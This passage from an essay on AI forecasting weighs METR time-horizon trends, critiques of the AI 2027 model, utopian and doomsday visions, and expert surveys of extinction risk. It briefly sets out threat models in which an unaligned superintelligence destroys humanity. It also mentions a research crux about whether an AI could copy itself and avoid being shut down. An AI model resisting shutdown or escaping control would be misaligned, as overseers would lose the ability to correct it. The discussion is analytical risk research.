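The AI would first have to do as well on ordinary work as on tests. Computers can score all the original tasks automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, works best on that kind of task. Real projects often have vague goals, and they involve other people and mistakes that are hard to undo. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as quickly on them as on the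 tidier ones, which suggests that messiness would delay AI's progress on real projects without preventing it.

Naam thinks work inside AI companies contradicts this. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, and that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. If it is growing, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of months, as they could with a constant gap, because the doubling time itself is wrong for real work. Kwa and colleagues studied test tasks that were only somewhat messy, so Naam's evidence is closer to the work that matters. But employees choose which jobs to give an AI, and they may give it harder ones as it improves, which would make its progress look slower than it is.

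METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Taking over AI research requires judging which experiments are worth running, so these results are probably more relevant than another doubling on tasks with a clear right answer.

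Good research also has to be worth its cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 on each 1% increase in speed, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. METR's estimates of the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people give equal value, ranged from $0 to $3,300. People had already highly optimised the training before the AI models started, and newer models may do better.

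Even very capable AI systems might not speed up research much if they have to wait for steps they can't make faster. Suppose AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast as people, but the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still go only five times as fast.

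METR tried to measure the overall effect and estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 and that its interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 (RSI means recursive self-improvement). At the lower end, a year's progress takes about nine months, and at the upper end it takes four. The acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

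Finally, faster research has to keep producing better AI. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. That doubling will take 75% as long (1.5 ÷ 2), and progress will accelerate. If it needs three times as much, it will take 150% as long, and progress will slow even though machines are doing all the work. Whether Good's intelligence explosion happens depends largely on which case is closer to the truth. METR's data cover a factor of about two, at one company, before any machine had matched its researchers, so they are weak evidence of what happens later.

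### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* does take a position on these steps. In its scenario, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, AI programmers become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, machines pass the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. People took this seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. His 2021 forecast of the next five years got the general course of AI development right, although he was wrong about some dates and about a flood of AI propaganda.

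The dates came partly from a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding at an AI company thirty times as fast and as cheaply as people. One version of the model extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes in 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to ordinary exponential growth and about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then shortened the timeline further to account for AI's help with research.

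The 10% matters a great deal. On the accelerating curve, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, the point at which the horizon becomes infinite. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. The horizon reaches that length in 73 months under ordinary exponential growth and in 37 months under the accelerating curve.

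In June 2025 a computational physicist who had gone through the code published a critique. He pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on almost the same date wherever it starts. If AI's horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, the formula above would put the superhuman coder only about eight months later. He also objected that the forecasters gave no data to support the 10% and kept it fixed in every simulation, although they varied other inputs to show their uncertainty.

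Many other accelerating curves would have fitted the data about as well. Suppose each doubling took 1% less time than the last instead of 10%. Three doublings would take 13.4 months instead of 12.2, a difference too small to detect in METR's noisy data. But the horizon would become infinite after 450 months instead of 45, in the 2060s instead of around the end of 2028. Early data cannot show how strongly a curve will bend upwards, just as they cannot show when an S-curve will level off.

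The forecasters had some reasons to expect acceleration. A person who can manage a two-month project can usually manage a four-month one, so the later doublings may need fewer new skills. And a machine that could do everything people do, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The critic replied that AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. The infinite-horizon argument is reasonable, but it doesn't give a date, because a curve that reaches infinity in the 2060s is equally consistent with it.

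Lifland accepted several of the criticisms. He made the 10% vary in later simulations and agreed to drop an argument that companies now release models sooner after training them. The critic had shown that this would mean the real trend was slower, not faster. If earlier models were held longer before release, more time passed between finished models than between their releases. Lifland still disagreed with him about the overall method.

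### Ahead of schedule or behind it

The AI Futures Project then revised its model and moved its dates later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on an article in The Guardian, says the new forecast put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

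In February 2026 he and Lifland checked the scenario's claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, machines pass the human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 42 months, until late 2028.

By November the project judged that reality was five months ahead of the scenario instead. Some of this change came from rapid AI progress in 2026, but the project had also changed how it graded. The February grade combined several measures, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, while the November one relied on METR's estimate for Anthropic. If the true figure is 1.3 and not 2, the scenario may be ahead of reality.

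The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about changing its forecasts when the evidence changes, as forecasters should. But its expected date for AI that can take over its own development moved from around 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s and back again in about twenty months, so a reader who had planned around any one of these dates would soon have had to plan again.

### Measurement and judgement

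The measured inputs to these models are mostly about the past, such as the price of computation, the success rates of AI systems on particular tasks, and the time people took on the shorter ones. Sarma and colleagues agree that trends in computing power and investment have predictive value. They also point out that the most influential models don't get the routine independent testing that climate and economic models do.

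The inputs that determine when superintelligence is forecast to arrive are mostly judgements. One is how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace the programmers at an AI company. Looking at the same chart, Lifland chose ten years and another forecaster on the same project chose a month and a half. Their answers differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take about two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

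Extending METR's trend by two or three doublings is therefore reasonable, provided the forecast is about scorable software tasks and allows for an error of a year or so. Extending it to the end of human research requires three numbers that METR's chart doesn't contain: a threshold, a rate of acceleration and an estimate of how much research each further improvement will need. Different values for these numbers can move the forecast date by decades.

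## How can utopian and doomsday visions be weighed against expert projections?

Kurzweil and Kokotajlo both calculated dates for superintelligence, but many readers mostly remember what they said would happen afterwards. A calculation about computing power can't show whether superintelligence would end disease or wipe out humanity. People get many of their beliefs about these outcomes from utopian and doomsday visions, which rarely include probabilities. Some researchers and forecasters do give probabilities, but their figures for the worst outcome can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

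### Paradise and extinction

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he says intelligence will then expand beyond our planet until it fills the universe, rearranging matter and energy into the best possible computer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a nearer and less cosmic version. In 2021 he wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and said exponential progress would soon bring a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

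The best-known doomsday text is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In it, the institute asked whether to risk creating "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). It also asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety then published a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

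Avin describes how such an extinction might happen. People build a superintelligent system but fail to align it, that is, to give it goals compatible with human interests. Even without any hostility towards humans, the system then pursues its goals so relentlessly that the planet becomes uninhabitable for us.

Avin borrows the phrase "half pipe of doom" from the biologist Drew Endy to describe how utopian and doomsday visions draw attention away from the many futures in between. Novelists and filmmakers make this worse because they have to entertain. They also tend to give AI a body, since a robot is easier to film than an algorithm. Nobody holds them to account if the future turns out differently.

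Both visions combine claims about what will happen with claims about what would be good. A reader could accept all of Kurzweil's predictions and still dislike the idea of turning the universe into a computer. *Technology Futures*, a report from acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, concludes that every account of a technological future contains assumptions and value judgements. It recommends that authors disclose their own, especially when they advise governments.

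### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher of science Nordmann (2007) makes a well-known objection to such visions in *If and Then*. He was criticising ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but Bareis and colleagues apply his argument to AI.

Nordmann objects to arguments that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for attention now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he thinks some enthusiasts move from this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. They drop the "if", although nobody has shown that the research can succeed.

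People leave out conditions in the same way when they argue about superintelligence. About 800,000 people die of cancer every month. If a superintelligent machine could cure cancer, and if people could build one safely this decade, then a month's delay might lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Someone who leaves out both conditions can accuse supporters of a pause of causing those deaths. Pessimists also leave out a condition when they go from saying that people might lose control of a superintelligent machine to discussing how to spend humanity's last years.

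Nordmann also distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. For example, a giant table could pass a Turing test if it listed a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place in an hour. This idea is not contradictory, but the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Showing that superintelligence breaks no physical law is therefore little evidence that anyone will build it.

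Nordmann accuses Nick Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compares this argument to that of creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when they don't get it, claim equal standing for their own view. He is right that two possibilities aren't equally likely just because neither can be ruled out. But Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require them to be, since a 10% chance would be reason enough to consider the possibility.

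Nordmann called the prospect of smarter-than-human computers "incredible", which was itself a forecast and now looks doubtful. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel now give a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

Another of Nordmann's examples has turned out differently from what he suggested. A workshop had noted that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits a minute a few years later. According to its draft minutes, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from a spelling device to the communication of thought, because a thought might not be located in an individual brain at all. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and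 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implants decode attempts to move the mouth and throat, so Nordmann may still be right about communicating thoughts. The workshop's forecast was too optimistic by at least several years, but it was a better guide than his objection.

His most practical argument is that ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to remote futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives. He contrasts this focus on remote futures with the response to climate change, where people first made sure the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody, he says, asks ethicists to consider life in a world under water. He would prefer people to ask why they should accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring.

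Defenders of speculative ethics reply that if ethicists wait until a technology is likely, scientists will lack guidance while it is still easy to change direction. They add that a possibility can deserve attention because of how bad it would be, as well as how likely it is, just as people fit smoke alarms although most houses never burn down. On this view, the debate over speculation distracts from the question of how ethicists can do the most good.

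This reply answers Nordmann's general complaint, but it also shows why his warning about the missing "if" matters. A householder can decide whether to buy a fire alarm by comparing its price with the chance of a fire. Readers can't make that kind of comparison when a vision has no probability attached, so they can't tell whether it deserves a few hours of thought or a government department to deal with it.

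### What a vision does now

Armin Grunwald, who heads the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe, responded to the same debate with a different way of studying visions. He agreed that speculative debates are not applied ethics, and wanted researchers to clarify first what kind of knowledge the speculation rests on. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) explain that people can think about the future only through their present knowledge, values, fears and expectations, because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can study the resulting visions even if they never come true.

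Grunwald's institute calls its method vision assessment, and Schneider (2023) sets it out as a list of questions. Researchers first analyse a vision by asking what problem and solution it describes, who is meant to act and what people do as a result. They may then evaluate it, for instance by asking whether it leaves room for democratic disagreement. Sometimes they also help people design alternatives, but they do not try to predict the future.

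Altman sees more technology as the solution, and a reader who believes its progress is unstoppable has little reason to discuss whether to stop it. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, assumes in its letter that people can still choose, puts human control above speed, and calls on developers to act at once.

Warnings of extinction can affect politics long before anyone knows whether they are accurate. According to Fisher and Severini, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement within two weeks by proposing measures for the global governance of AI. He spoke as though scientists and experts agreed about the danger, when they were deeply divided. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech that September. The Center also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety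 tests, but the governor rejected it in 2024.

Schneider's questions about plausibility include whether there is evidence for a vision's goals and for the means of reaching them, and whether various people find the vision plausible. The answers can easily differ, because a good storyteller may convince nearly everybody without evidence. Vision assessment is useful for finding hidden assumptions and tracing their influence, but it doesn't show whether those assumptions are true.

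Grunwald's colleague Knud Böhle made a related objection in *Desorientierung der TA oder Orientierungsgewinn?* (2015). He argued that researchers can do more than interpret stories even when they lack robust knowledge about consequences, and that they should study practices and processes. For AI, that would include how companies train, test and release their systems. Sand adds in *On “not having a future”* that technology assessment has paid most attention to the visions of a rather elite group. Researchers who study only famous visions may miss what a call-centre worker or a nurse expects from AI.

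Bareis and colleagues used a similar approach to review 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, including some that tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. According to one paper, AI would develop motivations when it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. These faults are serious, but the best arguments for worrying may not share them. A machine wouldn't need to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal, and the review covered only papers in two academic databases, while Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate.

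### Religion, money and mood

Critics often dismiss utopian and doomsday visions for resembling religion. Kurzweil promises a form of eternal life and a universe that wakes up, and pessimists warn of a day of judgement. When an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini list several writers who accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for religious argument.

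The resemblance between these visions and religious prophecy may explain why people find them attractive, but it can't show that they are false. In 1950 someone could fairly have compared warnings about the hydrogen bomb to the Book of Revelation, since both involve fire from the sky and the end of cities, but the comparison would not have helped anyone judge whether the bomb would work. The resemblance does give readers a reason to check whether the evidence justifies the believers' confidence. Kurzweil's claim that the Singularity is our destiny fails that check, whether or not the claim is religious.

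Other critics point to financial motives. The investor Marc Andreessen described people who warn about AI as either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". By opportunists, he meant company heads who would profit from regulations that kept out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so the same argument could apply to his optimism. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres instead trace techno-optimism to a political ideology that they consider friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

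A speaker's interests matter a great deal when the audience has to take her word for something, such as an unpublished result from inside an AI company, and less when she gives an argument that others can check. But she also chooses which arguments to give. An estate agent who mentions only a house's good points may say nothing false, but a buyer should still ask about its faults. People with opposing interests can help a reader because each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out.

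Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent pessimist, has suggested that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in mood than in technical knowledge. He attributed his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, his worry is weaker evidence of danger, but his arguments could still be correct.

### Prophecies that nobody survives

People have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, but these failures are weaker evidence against the next prediction than they seem. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would have been left to record it, so the list of past predictions could contain only failures.

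Suppose a hundred past prophecies of human extinction each had an independent 1% chance of coming true. The chance that all of them would fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An observer on another planet who saw a 63% chance that humanity would be gone would learn something from seeing us still here. But people on Earth can count the prophecies only if all of them have failed, so they would find the same perfect record of failure even if the risk had been higher. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about the risk from our own survival.

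Philosophers still disagree about this reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By analogy, humanity's survival might be evidence that the risks were low. Given this disagreement, the record of failed doomsday predictions deserves less weight than it seems to, but perhaps still some.

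Predictions of wars, plagues and famines don't have this problem, because those events leave survivors and historians can check what happened. We can also study past extinctions of other species. If earlier prophets relied on scripture or comets, their failures show that those methods are poor, but have little bearing on an argument about machines. Worthless predictions of an event don't make it less likely, and this also applies to predictions from experts who would say "soon" whether or not AGI was near.

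Failed predictions of utopia count fully as evidence against new ones, because people would still be around to notice if one had come true, and none has. Henry Adams, for example, expected progress to look like a straight line to infinity by 2025, and it doesn't. Failed predictions of doomsday are weaker evidence, because a correct one could have left nobody to notice.

### Assumptions that experts share with visionaries

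It would be convenient if visions contained all the doubtful assumptions and expert projections contained only evidence. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone with an opinion about the long-run future of AI has to answer three questions that science can't settle:

- Can people create intelligence that isn't biological, and could they tell if they had?
- How far ahead is it sensible to predict technology?
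- Will innovation continue to accelerate, or will it become steady or stagnate?

Experts often answer these questions without saying so. The curves that AI Impacts fits to its survey answers eventually approach 100%, so its method assumes that high-level machine intelligence is possible. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. That may be prudent, but his results could not show a large change after that period.

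Sceptics also make assumptions about the direction of progress. Theodore Modis, who prefers S-curves to Kurzweil's exponentials, fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. It has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising. Economists have estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If that continues, the world will have to double its research effort every 13 years to progress at the same rate. But it might not continue if machines do the research, and the two sides disagree about this.

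Expert surveys can also reflect assumptions taken from utopian or doomsday visions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini point out that around 68% of the respondents to one set of polls came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Many of them had probably absorbed the idea of the Singularity already. If so, the polls may have recorded Kurzweil's view as expert opinion.

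This is a good criticism of those polls, although it doesn't show how much the influence changed the predicted dates. Respondents may have believed that AI was coming because they had good evidence. The results of the later AI Impacts surveys, which drew on the whole field, are also harder to explain this way.

Fisher and Severini are less convincing when they treat all three questions as beyond scientific proof. Someone who defines AGI by what a machine can do doesn't need to know whether it has "genuine" intelligence. Forecasters can also test claims about acceleration over a few years, even if no test settles them for a century. Visions and expert projections therefore differ in degree. The advantage of a projection is that other people can more easily find and change its assumptions, such as Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, while the claim that a future is unstoppable contains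 no such figure to change.

### Six steps or three routes

A reader can make a vision easier to examine by breaking it into steps. Extinction from AI by 2100 might require all of the following:

1. Smarter-than-human machines are possible.
2. People build them early enough.
3. The machines pursue goals of their own.
4. Those goals conflict with human survival.
5. People fail to stop them.
6. The conflict kills everyone.

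If each of the six steps has an 80% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 95% each, it is 74%, and at 50% each, it is below 2%. Very few people could explain why they were 95% sure of every step rather than 80%, yet that difference nearly triples the result.

Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps in a doomsday story to show that the whole can be unlikely even if each step sounds likely. The same arithmetic applies to utopias, which also need many things to go right. But people often misuse it by estimating each step as though it were independent of the others. If the first five steps had happened, we would have learned a lot about the world, and the sixth would probably look more likely.

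An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of the six steps has a 95% chance. Otherwise AI is easy to control and each step has a 35% chance. Someone who considers any one step alone will put it at

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8,

and will get 26% if she multiplies six of these. The correct answer is

0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55,

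which is more than twice as high. The steps tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on whether AI is hard to control.

There may also be more than one route to the same outcome. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Refuting the most popular story removes only one route. But if all three routes depend on the same mistake, their combined chance could be as low as 10%.

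The result also depends on which outcome a person breaks into steps. A pessimist can list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that we have a 26% chance of surviving. An optimist can list six things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, give each the same 80% chance, and conclude that we have a 26% chance of dying out. They can't both be right, and the arithmetic doesn't show who has made the mistake. Breaking a vision into steps is most useful for finding where two people disagree, and less reliable for calculating the final probability.

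### What forecasters say about extinction

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the probability of the worst outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%.

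In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so they considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end humanity. Toby Ord estimated that an engineered pandemic was about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, a slightly broader category than extinction. Careful people can therefore disagree about which dangers are more likely, as well as how likely each one is.

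Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They might worry more in general, as Hinton suggested, or they might have a reasonable opinion about something all three risks share, such as how well governments cope with emergencies.

The makeup of the groups may also have influenced the figures. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members take extinction risks very seriously. More than half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The published medians therefore come from people who were willing to spend months debating these risks and may not be typical of their professions.

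Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the Institute asked the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An Institute staff member thought the tournament participants would have been less affected, since many experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large, a factor of 1,000, would turn 1% into 0.001%.

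### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Institute recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and eleven specialists who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned specialists.

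Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end the medians had moved to 0.12% and 20%, though many participants said they had not changed their forecasts because of the project's arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

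The Institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and they concentrated on ones that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would close the gap between the median pair of participants by 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or about 5%.

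Such alarming evidence may do little to narrow the disagreement, because it would make both groups more worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned group puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a gap of about 19.9 points. The concerned group sees a 60% chance that somebody will find the dangerous ability, and would raise its estimate to 22% if that happens or lower it to 17% if it doesn't. The sceptics see a 10% chance of the finding, and would move to 0.75% or 0.05%. Weighted by these chances, each group's possible estimates average to its present one. The gap would grow to about 21.3 points if the ability is found and shrink to about 17 if it isn't.

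In relative terms, though, the alarming result brings the groups much closer. The concerned group's estimate would go from 167 times as high as the sceptics' to about 29 times as high. The sceptics can therefore revise their estimate by a large factor even when the gap in percentage points hardly changes.

The economic effects of AI and many measures of its abilities were not strong cruxes. The most useful questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, while those for the sceptics were more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of machines seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This is reasonable for people who trust their peers, but nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

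The groups did not disagree much about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough idea of how dangerous it thinks such AI would be:

0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13% and 0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%.

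Almost the whole disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, so better forecasts of its arrival would do very little to settle the argument.

The Institute found several disagreements that did help explain the gap. The groups differed on how soon AI would go from exceeding people in most fields to being far ahead in all of them, and on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also differed on whether killing everyone would remain difficult and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

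The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore do not think that powerful AI is safe, but expect any serious trouble to come slowly.

The two groups differed because they had different ideas about what is normal. The sceptics took as their reference class the way the world usually changes, which is slowly, while the concerned group took what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Sceptics can reply that no technology has ever killed everyone, and the concerned group that nobody has ever built a species more intelligent than humans.

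The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the report suggested that this is unavoidable, because people who expect a break with the past need an argument for it, while their opponents can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too. That sign would be stronger if those records included more questions about AI. In the tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

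### One number from two

Someone who wants a single figure may be tempted to average the two groups. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. But statisticians often average log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

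√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017.

Converting this back into a probability gives 1.7%, about a sixth of the ordinary average.

A reader who thinks one group is right, and would bet equally on either, should average the two probabilities, which gives 10%. Averaging log-odds, which gives 1.7%, makes more sense for a reader who thinks each group has part of the evidence and has made an equally large mistake in the opposite direction. Both groups would have to change their odds by a factor of about 14 to reach 1.7%.

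The log-odds average is very sensitive to how small the smaller number is. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.17%. This is worrying because people's answers to questions about tiny risks depend heavily on the wording. The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, since it is almost the same whether a sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a billion.

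A reader can also give the groups unequal weight. Someone who thinks the sceptics are four times as likely to be right gets 0.8 × 0.12% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4%. To get below 1%, she would need to be more than 95% confident in the sceptics.

No formula can correct for how the Institute chose the participants. It recruited eleven people because they were worried and eleven because they were not, so an average that weights the two groups equally reflects its recruitment as much as expert opinion. If it had recruited sixteen sceptics and six concerned participants, the average over everyone would have been lower, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. For most purposes, reporting both groups' figures and why they differ is more informative than reporting either average.

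### Putting visions and projections to use

One difficulty with the doomsday vision is that a machine that killed everyone would still need electricity and spare parts. At present, people run the power stations and factories that supply them.

A utopian or doomsday vision draws attention to an outcome that a trend chart would never suggest. A scenario puts events in order, so an engineer can object that nobody could build that many automatic factories in the time it allows. A projection can extend a measurable trend, such as the share of factory work that robots do, to show when machines might manage without us if the trend continued. An expert's probability is a judgement about everything nobody has measured, and others can compare it with rival judgements. Avin cautions that surveys of such opinions show what people think but not why, so he would treat them as evidence of current beliefs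 more than as calibrated predictions.

If the projection is that full automation is many decades away, the fast version of the doomsday vision becomes less likely, but the slow version that many sceptics take seriously is barely affected. One could similarly check the utopian vision against the time it takes to test a drug for ageing in people. Even a superintelligent chemist would have to wait to see whether the patients lived longer, unless it could predict the results without a trial.

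Utopian and doomsday visions also raise questions about value that experts cannot answer with projections. Two people could agree on how likely intelligence is to fill the universe with computers, yet one could see that outcome as the purpose of history and the other as the end of everything she cares about.

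## How should anyone act on forecasts that cannot yet be scored?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about smarter-than-human computers before anyone can score the forecasts, and doing nothing is also a decision. Many of these decisions can be made without knowing when such computers will arrive. A driver can decide to carry a spare tyre without knowing when she will have a puncture, as long as she judges that one is likely enough to justify the cost of the tyre.

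### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and saves 20 if powerful AI systems arrive early, say before 2032, and saves nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected saving is 20p, so the precaution pays when

20p > 1, or p > 0.05.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and saves 20 if smarter-than-human computers arrive early. Someone who puts the probability of early arrival at 10% expects a net gain of 1, and someone who puts it at 50% expects a net gain of 9, so both should buy the precaution despite their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 2% expects to lose 0.6 and should refuse. The disagreement between 10% and 50% may still matter for another decision, since a precaution that costs 4 and saves the same 20 is worth buying only if the probability is above 20%.

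The calculation assumes that people agree about the cost and the saving, but often they don't. If the precaution works only half the time, the break-even probability doubles to 10%. If it always works but does an extra 1 of damage when powerful systems arrive late, the condition becomes 20p > 1 + (1 − p), which raises the break-even point to about 9.5%. Sarma and colleagues write that badly designed regulation could favour large companies over small ones, obstruct open-source software and discourage research. They point out that people tend to give such harms too little weight, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

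### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

As the stakes rise, a precaution becomes worth taking at lower probabilities. One that would prevent a loss 20 billion times its cost is worth taking if the chance of needing it is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a trillion. The decision depends on which probability is right, and no evidence about superintelligence could distinguish between them.

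Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

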